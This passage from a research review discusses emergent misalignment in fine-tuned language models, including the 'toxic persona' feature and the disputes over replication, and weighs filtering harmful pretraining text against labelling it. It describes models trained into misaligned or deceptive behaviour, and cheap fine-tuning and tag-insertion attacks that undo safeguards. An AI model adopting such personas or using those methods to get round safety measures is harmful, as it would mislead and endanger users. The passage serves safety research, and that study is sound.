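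The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for bad advice or insecure code. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Because a reward score contains far less information than 6,000 written answers, they suspect that training drew on something the model already represented.

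To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features and was trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they steered the model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity while it was writing.

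Ten features had the strongest influence on misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine involve sarcasm or satire, including satirical bad advice. Steering in both directions is good evidence that these features influence behavior, but it doesn't establish which pretraining documents produced them.

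The toxic persona feature also became more active with small amounts of bad data. In mixtures of good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared on the test only once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad, but the feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%.

Reversing the change took very little benign data. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure code examples and fine-tuned it again on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. The paper gives the total as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, although 35 steps of four make 140. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

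That result comes from one misaligned model and two benign datasets. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misbehavior without undoing the insecure coding the model had first learned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a handful of aligned examples appeared to erase misalignment almost at once, but traced most of this effect to differences in response length. With the lengths evened out, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

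OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) later examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The feature with the largest drop is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought every misaligned model's score below 1%. Yet suppressing the features best at restoring good behavior often did little to make the original model misbehave. Bad-advice training thus seems both to strengthen a bad character and to weaken the usual one, as we would expect if the characters' weights must add up to 100%. But losing some of the usual character is not enough to produce a bad one.

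### How widespread the effect is

Work from 2026 confirmed that emergent misalignment exists but is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 models with publicly available parameters on insecure and on secure code, twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference in misalignment between the two kinds of code in both runs. Three others showed a significant difference in one run. One of the two models affected in both runs had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared.

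Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, mostly with a matched control that had the same prompts and good answers. They tested eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and abuse, on subjects outside the training data. If *r* is a model's rate of misbehavior before fine-tuning and *r*′ its rate afterwards, their score is

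(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves whenever it can. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the benign controls hardly changed.

When the base rate is high, a smaller increase produces the same score. A model that rises from 60% to 77% scores 17/40, or about 0.43, and so does one that rises from 0% to 43%. Deception had base rates of 46% to 70%, so its large scores correspond to smaller increases than the same scores would at a low base rate.

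Both ends of the ranking may also be misleading. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points of general ability during fine-tuning, so some of its apparent misbehavior may be incompetence. The fine-tuning method trains small additions to a model instead of all its parameters. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design, it reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, so the model's near-perfect score may mean that the training barely affected it. The other model with a low average, Gemma-4-31B, is also recent, but two models are too few to conclude that newer ones are safer.

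Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects. The results also depend on the test. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave no misaligned answers on average to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but the wider test detected more discrimination, with a score of 0.18. Training on bad advice also affects small models, so the threshold of 200 billion parameters probably depends on the training data and the test rather than applying to emergent misalignment in general.

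### Whether a character explains the effect

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported only the model layer with the best result. Both choices make the correlation look stronger than it would be for single prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

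Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with models they instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave more evil answers on average, but closeness to the fine-tuning data made no consistent difference. If fine-tuning only switched on the same persona, both sets of models should have shown the same pattern.

The researchers also rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misaligned answers fell by about half on average, though some changes of format weakened the effect more than others. This suggests that bad advice has such a strong effect because the training examples resemble the test questions, which are mostly requests for advice or opinions.

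These results rule out a uniform switch to one evil character, but not an explanation based on characters. In the formula, the weight of each character depends on the prompt. Fine-tuning could raise the saboteur's weight a lot for prompts that resemble the training data and hardly at all for others, which would produce the pattern Li and colleagues found. A stronger objection comes from their experiment with a model trained on bad medical advice, from which they removed the direction of misalignment extracted from a model trained on insecure code. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. Different kinds of bad data evidently don't all strengthen the same character.

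*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that a fine-tuned model's ability to play characters also degrades, so the model gets worse at keeping them apart. In the formula, this would change how each character acts as well as how often the model plays it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of text these characters come from. They found features that could produce misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for the text that most activated those features. Recurring themes included fictional villains, domination and manipulation. Because the search was retrospective, it cannot establish that such text causes misalignment.

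Vetter and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on the documents they had found, to test whether these caused misalignment. Lightly edited human-written documents, paired with suitable questions, did not reliably do so. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers also had another language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with few incoherent ones. In the model that reached 10.4%, the same procedure with random documents produced a rate of 4.0%, so the villainous content contributed to the misalignment.

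Vetter and colleagues' finding that human-written text failed to make assistants harmful is important because most harmful text on the internet is human-written. It suggests that a story about a villain teaches the model to portray a villain without making the assistant more like one, while examples written as an assistant's own answers do make the assistant more like one. Wang and colleagues' experiments with ordinary human-written data also support this, since broad misalignment appeared only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. But Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned finished assistants on at most 1,000 documents per model, so their test would miss any effects that come from pretraining on billions of words.

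The connection can also form in stages. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trained models on documents that attribute several behaviors to one character. Later fine-tuning on one of those behaviors brought out another that was not in the fine-tuning data. A description of a behavior can thus have no visible effect until fine-tuning on an unrelated behavior makes the character relevant.

### Where the comparison with children holds and where it fails

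Studies of models need an unexposed group, just as studies of families do. Almost any fine-tuning can erode good behavior a little, so Schreiber and Goldstein count only the difference in behavior between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code. Some models also misbehave before they see any bad examples. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% on Wang and colleagues' misalignment test before they trained it on bad advice. A reader who didn't know that base rate would attribute all of the model's later misbehavior to the bad advice.

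Moderators also apply to models, and the evidence for them is much better than it is for families. In Rochester, Thornberry and colleagues could not establish that good relationships weaken the effect of childhood maltreatment, because they had few cases and could not assign people to relationships. Betley and colleagues controlled whether the training examples included an educational reason for the insecure code. The assistant wrote insecure code in both conditions, but the outcome changed with the reason. Size, format and the share of bad examples also moderate the effect, though less consistently.

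Learning an act is different from performing it, as Bandura showed with children who had watched an adult attack a doll. The same distinction applies to language models. GPT-4o could already write insecure code and speak like a villain before anyone fine-tuned it, and steering made it speak like one without further training. Fine-tuning mostly changed which of its abilities the model used, so a model that behaves well on a test may still have learned everything it would need to behave badly.

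The comparison with abused children fails in one respect, because a model trained on text about cruelty is not a victim of that cruelty. Much of the research on families concerns what abuse does to the victim, such as causing depression, fear or difficulty trusting a partner. Explanations that depend on such injury, and remedies that work by healing it, have no counterpart in the experiments described here.

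A child also learns from a few people, on whom the child depends, so a child with one violent parent may have few other examples of how parents act. A model's training text contains millions of examples, and training adjusts the model to predict the abuser, the victim, the neighbor who called the police and the judge who passed sentence. Adding another violent character therefore need not make violence more likely when the model plays an assistant. How much weight the model gives that character matters more than whether the character appears in the training text.

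Finally, researchers can assign a model's exposure, which avoids the problems of poverty, genes and memory that weaken every study of families. Small samples are still a problem, though. Schreiber and Goldstein collected over a million answers, yet three of their models showed the effect in one training run and not in the other. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Like a thousand observations of one child, a thousand answers from one trained model describe it precisely but reveal little about how another model trained the same way would turn out.

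## The case for removing harmful text before training

GPT-4o learned how to misbehave during pretraining, before anyone fine-tuned it on bad examples. Supporters of filtering want to remove harmful text before pretraining starts. If a model never learns how to grow a pathogen, nobody can extract the method with a clever prompt or by stealing the model.

Supporters of filtering also argue that removing knowledge after training is unreliable. Unlearning methods, which try to do this, often leave some of the harmful content behind or damage other abilities, according to *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

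The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, but people who download a model can leave the screening out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier safeguards for such models failed within several hundred steps of further training.

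### How a filter works

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes every document that contains certain words. It can't distinguish a recipe for a poison from a warning about one. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer then removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

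Two numbers describe a filter's errors. Recall is the share of harmful documents that it removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that really were harmful. Precision depends heavily on the base rate of harmful text. If *h* is the share of documents that are harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of harmless documents removed by mistake, then

precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

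Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, estimated that between 2.1% and 4.1% of pages in three large web collections are toxic. Text about making weapons is presumably much rarer. Suppose a filter removes 80% of harmful pages and 2% of harmless ones, and we apply it to 100,000 pages:

| Target | Harmful pages | Removed | Missed | Harmless pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
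| Toxic text, 4% of pages | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 | 1,920 | 63% |
| Weapons text, 0.1% of pages | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,998 | 4% |

The filter is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second it discards 25 harmless pages for each harmful one. Published precision figures can therefore be misleading. Mendu and colleagues' classifier, HarmFormer, had a precision of 88% and a recall of 81%, but they measured these on test data from which they had removed most of the safe pages.

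Losing 2% of harmless text at random would hardly matter, but a filter's mistakes cluster around the subject it targets. Most of the pages HarmFormer wrongly flagged were ones, such as news stories, that reported hatred or violence without endorsing it. The harmless text that a filter for biological weapons removes will mostly be about biology.

Running a classifier only on pages flagged by a blocklist helps, because harmful pages are more common among them. Suppose the blocklist flags 8,420 of the 100,000 pages, including all 100 pages about weapons. The classifier then wrongly removes about 166 harmless pages instead of 1,998, and precision rises from 4% to about a third. The real gain would be smaller, because harmless pages with blocked terms are harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

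### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of a model. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 8.4% of pretraining documents contained at least two of the terms. For some of the data, a classifier then reviewed the documents the blocklist flagged. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

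The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it caught. The weak filter was identical in pretraining, but in midtraining it kept blocklisted documents that the classifier cleared, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Since all the models trained on the same amount of text, a filtered model's ignorance can't be due to less training.

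The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and laboratory techniques that could be used for good or harm. The questions are harmless, but they serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model answered about half of them correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models did no better than chance when the test didn't show the possible answers. When it did, filtering lowered scores by less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

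O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and predicting the end of a passage. They had not trained the models to hold conversations or carry out tasks, so these results may not apply to a finished assistant.

Filtering had its clearest advantage in resisting attempts to restore the removed knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards could. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, could even be undone by accident, because fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly removed its protection. The filtered models learned nothing about the missing subject from the same articles.

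Filtering doesn't stop a model from using harmful information that it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of scientific papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together. This is a serious limit now that many assistants can search the web. Filtering still protects against the misuse of knowledge that is hard to find, or that a model must combine from many sources.

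### Anthropic's experiment on weapons information

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training text. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP test from 33.7% to 30.8%, each plus or minus 0.4 points.

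The reported reduction is 33% because it is measured against the 25% that guessing alone would score. The unfiltered model beat guessing by 8.7 points and the filtered model by 5.8, which is a third less. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered one about 8. Filtering had a real effect, but the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, and the filtered one still knew two-thirds as much.

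Performance on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, and code did not get significantly worse at the chosen threshold. Mathematics results varied more across thresholds. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a classifier. Chen and colleagues tried six methods and scored most of them on test documents written by a language model, using F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The best method, at 0.96, was to give Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and ask it to flag violations. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried using the small model first and Claude second. Training on text filtered this way made the model slightly *better* at the weapons questions. They suspect that the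 test documents were too unlike real web pages, in which case a high F1 is a poor guide to how well a filter will work.

### Filtering single tokens

A history of a war may contain one paragraph on nerve gas. Filtering by document means either keeping that paragraph or discarding the whole history. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, either replacing a harmful token with a placeholder or leaving it visible without training the model to predict it.

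Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to learn much that is dangerous. They labeled tokens using about 600 features that responded to medical content. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. Rathi and Radford then trained a small classifier on the labels and ran it over the whole training set.

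For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. The strength of each method was measured by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was 1/7,000 of the original amount when tokens were replaced and about 1/30 when documents were removed. Both methods had a stronger effect on larger models. Models trained on token-filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams and did about as well as unfiltered models on subjects outside biology and medicine.

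However, when the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the filtering threshold partly made up for a poor classifier, especially in larger models, but it made the models worse at other tasks.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that tolerates such errors. Developers direct what a model learns from text marked as dangerous into a reserved set of parameters, which they can later delete. Unmarked dangerous text also tended to affect mostly those parameters. In a test on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused, whether the filter removed only biology articles or also those on neighboring subjects.

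Some harmful knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge, however finely the text is filtered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking, since attacking a computer system and defending it take much the same skills. It also lists as open questions whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need wider filters, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they acknowledge that very capable models might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses.

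### The cost of putting knowledge back

The resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is large compared with other safeguards but small in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text.

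Researchers tested whether fine-tuning could undo data removal in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Predictions about viral proteins got worse, especially in larger models, while predictions about other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

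O'Brien and colleagues argue that data would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous documents should be harder to assemble than these harmless substitutes. The argument is good where the knowledge is scarce, but it doesn't apply to viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases, or to anything else an attacker can download.

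Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to use the removed text to make filtering harder to undo. They filtered out medical documents, then after every 50 ordinary training steps took one step that made the model *worse* at predicting some of those documents. An attacker had to train the resulting model, which had about 1 billion parameters, on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. After document filtering alone, 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, were enough.

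A twentyfold improvement is large, but 2 million tokens are still very few. Both figures are also far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. Learning to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers is easier than learning to answer expert questions. On medical questions, the suppressed models kept some advantage over document filtering until the end of the attack but lost their advantage over token filtering. The method also trains the model on the harmful text, which the original idea was to remove.

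### What leading developers do

Large developers filter dangerous knowledge out of training data, but they disclose few details. OpenAI removed hazardous biological information from the training data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, using filters it had already used for GPT-4o. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. For GPT-5, whose weights aren't public, OpenAI says only that classifiers help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the data. These descriptions don't include the share of text the filters removed or a comparison with an unfiltered model, so outsiders can't tell how much the filters achieved.

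*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had come to disclose less about their filtering. Earlier developers published their filters and sometimes the filtered data. More recent reports mostly contain only a general sentence or two about filtering, and those on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 do not mention filtering for harmful content at all. The survey also found that interest had moved from filtering to post-training.

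### The objection that filtered models understand less

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, provided the best-known evidence against filtering out toxic text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text from which they had removed documents above various toxicity scores. The more they removed, the less toxic text the models produced, but the worse the models became at recognizing it, even after fine-tuning for that task. Most kinds of question answering also suffered:

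| Documents removed | Text kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The results in the first three rows could be due to having less text. But in the last row, removing the *least* toxic documents improved the results, which counts against that explanation. Models trained with that filter were also the best at recognizing toxicity. One reason may be that toxic text isn't necessarily worthless. In another collection that Longpre and colleagues studied, books were both unusually toxic and unusually well written. Leaving them out reduced toxic output by 6% and the ability to recognize toxicity by 1%.

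These losses are small, and a developer could accept them and use a separate, unfiltered model to detect abuse. It would be worse if a model that doesn't recognize harmful requests couldn't learn to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. Replacing medical tokens in the training data produced a model that refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. Removing whole documents produced a model that refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

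Rathi and Radford explain why this doesn't contradict Longpre and colleagues. A model that has never trained on medical words can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Insults mostly use familiar words, so to recognize them a model must know how people use those words to hurt. The success with medicine is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would get a model to refuse to write harassment. Some researchers even report benefits from adding toxic text to pretraining.

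### The objection that filters remove people

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on samples of web pages, counting how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. They sorted people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries such as African Americans. The five filters aimed at harmful content generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men:

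| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

The bias is consistent, but its effect on the whole collection is slight. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and, by the table's figures, 21.2% after the harshest of these filters. The other two filters, which target low quality instead of harm, removed more mentions of men. The harsher one would raise women's share to nearly 25%. Many developers use both types, so the combined effect could raise or lower women's share.

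The average doesn't show what kind of text is lost, though. Among Western women, the harm filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. The greater danger is that a filter removes a group's own discussion of its life along with the abuse aimed at it. Their study could not measure this because it counted only named people with entries in a public database.

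The filters also flagged different text as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. One word list mostly caught sexual terms. The other mostly caught terms connected with race, and its most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", which are more likely to come from history and biography than from hate speech. Better classifiers would reduce these errors. Mendu and colleagues' classifier, for example, has a separate category for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. But every filter still reflects somebody's judgment about which harms matter.

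### Why knowledge is easier to remove than a tendency

O'Brien and colleagues asked why filtering worked for biology when other researchers had gotten poor results with toxicity. They attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behavior could still make them misbehave.

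The researchers' speculative explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. If those documents are missing, a model can't easily reconstruct a laboratory procedure from the rest. Toxicity and willingness to help with a crime don't require that precision. A model can learn contempt from novels, politics and family quarrels and express it in ordinary words, so filtering would have to remove much of literature to prevent that.

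Still, filtering can affect how a model tends to behave. Longpre and colleagues' models trained on filtered data produced less toxic text, at least when nobody was trying to corrupt them. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers, which might make models both less able and less inclined to do so. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to stories about misbehaving AI, and Tice and colleagues have trained a model without text about AI. But an inclination to deceive could come from almost any story about people, whereas evading a particular monitoring system requires specific facts, as growing a pathogen does. The evidence is therefore strong that filtering can keep a model from acquiring a specialized capability, but considerably weaker that it can change the model's tendencies.

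## The case for keeping harmful text and labelling it

Some researchers would rather label harmful text than remove it, because filtering changes a model's knowledge more than its tendencies. They want the model to recognize cruelty or fraud and associate it with a warning.

Part of the case for labelling is that filtering does damage. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on filtered text, the models became worse at recognizing toxic text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, add that good training text is already scarce and that less varied text can make a model less robust. Labelling also makes a classifier's mistakes less harmful. If a classifier mistakes a history of slavery for hate speech, a filter deletes the document, but a model can still learn the facts from it if it is only mislabelled.

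Labelling does not keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, though. A model that learns to predict a labelled recipe for a nerve agent has still learned the recipe. Labelling is therefore an alternative to filtering mainly when the concern is how a model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do.

### Conditional training

In conditional training, developers score each passage with a classifier, put a tag in front of it based on the score, and train the model to predict the text as usual. Because the tag comes first, the model learns the probability of the text given the tag. When people use the model, the developers start its output with the "good" tag.

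Suppose a forum comment reads "Thanks for the recipe. Only an idiot would use margarine." If each sentence gets its own tag, the model trains on the tag "good" followed by the first sentence, then the tag "bad" followed by the second. It learns from both sentences, but also that the insult belongs after "bad".

Now suppose that 600 of 1,000 replies in hostile threads contain an insult. The classifier correctly tags 95% of the insulting replies as bad, and wrongly tags 5% of the polite ones:

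| Tag | Insulting replies | Polite replies | Share insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 380 | 7% |
| Bad | 570 | 20 | 97% |
| No tags used | 600 | 400 | 60% |

A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would insult people in 7% of its replies after the "good" tag, compared with 60% if it had trained without tags. That 7% comes entirely from insults that the classifier missed.

A filter based on the same classifier would also give 7%, because it would leave in the same 410 replies. Unlike a filtered model, the tagged model has learned from the other 590, which may help it understand language and recognize abuse. But it has also learned to produce replies like them, so anyone who can insert the "bad" tag will get insults 97% of the time.

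### The first experiments with tags in pretraining

Two teams tested tagging pretraining text in early 2023. One, at NVIDIA, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters for *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023). They split their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity from 0 to 1. They added an opening such as "This is a toxic post. Post:" to most samples that scored 0.5 or more, and the non-toxic equivalent to most that scored below 0.1. They left about 65% of all samples unchanged.

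They then had each model continue a prompt 25 times and checked whether any continuation was toxic. When the prompt began with the non-toxic label, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 61% lower on average than for models trained without labels. Filtering lowered that chance by only 17%, even though the researchers replaced the toxic samples with clean ones so that the filtered models trained on just as much text.

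Most of the advantage came from including the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction fell by about 54 percentage points, to around 7%, which is less than filtering achieved. So the tags gave developers an effective way to ask for clean text but did little to change what the models wrote by default. The tagged models were also 1.3% better at detecting bias, which weakly supports the idea that labelled exposure helps a model recognize harm.

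Korbak and colleagues tagged individual sentences, which worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. Their models were tiny by current standards, with only 124 million parameters. The average toxicity of the models' text, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011 with tags. Filtering was also effective, but it reduced general ability more than tagging did in two of the three tasks.

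The tags did not stop a determined search from finding prompts that brought out toxic text. Korbak and colleagues ran the search with another language model, and toxicity scores kept rising over ten rounds with no sign of leveling off. The scores were still up to ten times lower than the standard model's.

They also tried to keep personal details, such as email addresses, out of the model's output. The score for leaked details was 0.0013 when they used tags throughout training, 0.0018 when they introduced tags halfway through, and 0.0023 when they used them only for the last tenth. Starting late also meant training on fewer tagged examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity. Google later tagged a fraction of the pretraining data for its much larger PaLM 2, and Korbak and colleagues report that this gave good results for toxicity.

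### *Safety Pretraining*

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete attempt to label harmful text, a model with 1.7 billion parameters called SafeLM. The researchers used two classifiers to score web documents for harm from 0 to 5, and took the higher score to reduce the chance of missing harmful text.

A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to explain what was harmful or sensitive about the subject. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and why it was wrong. The rewriting was meant to keep the facts and add context, but the printed part of the conversation leaves out the city, the year and the number of victims.

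They turned the worst documents, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant politely refuses and explains why. They also rewrote these dialogues as essays and articles, which they call moral education.

Finally, the researchers inserted a special warning tag at random points in harmful text, making up 5% of each passage. The tag can also guide the model's writing. A procedure called Safe Beam Search keeps several draft continuations and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then keeps the most fluent of the rest.

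To test these steps, Maini and colleagues gave the models ordinary post-training, including examples of refusals. All of them then refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to erode refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
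|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model never exposed to harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering worked well, because that experiment tested whether models knew about dangerous biology and this one tested whether they would comply with harmful requests. The filter here was also much harsher, removing everything with even a slight risk.

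The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but in the table it lowered the rate by only 5 points, compared with 10 for rewriting, 8.5 for refusals and about 12 for the tags. Each figure partly depends on the order in which the researchers added the steps. Refusals and moral education are also new examples of good behavior rather than labels, and a developer could add similar examples to filtered data without keeping any of the original harmful text.

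Maini and colleagues also argue that tags must come early, because a model first trained on them in fine-tuning still complied with about 30% of harmful requests. But that model had standard pretraining, without the rewritten documents, refusals or moral education. It is fairer to compare how much the tags reduced compliance in each case. Late tags cut it from 38.8% to about 30%, and early tags cut it from 20% to about 8%. The two drops are similar in percentage points, but early tags removed more than half of the remaining failures, while late tags removed less than a quarter.

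Maini and colleagues compare their method to raising children, who first learn about violence and injustice from adults who explain them. The comparison may be a useful source of ideas, but the only evidence that the method works is in the table, and those results come from a small model and one kind of fine-tuning.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also label bad examples in post-training. In inoculation prompting, the label is an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. Developers add this instruction to the prompt during training and leave it out afterwards.

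Using harmless traits, Tan and colleagues showed that telling a model to display a trait during training can keep it from learning that trait. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered general questions in English, still often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

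The method also worked when the traits appeared in separate examples. After training on half Spanish and half French answers, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples included the instruction to speak Spanish during training, the model reliably answered in French. The separation wasn't perfect, because inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it worse at learning to write in capitals. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not have this problem.

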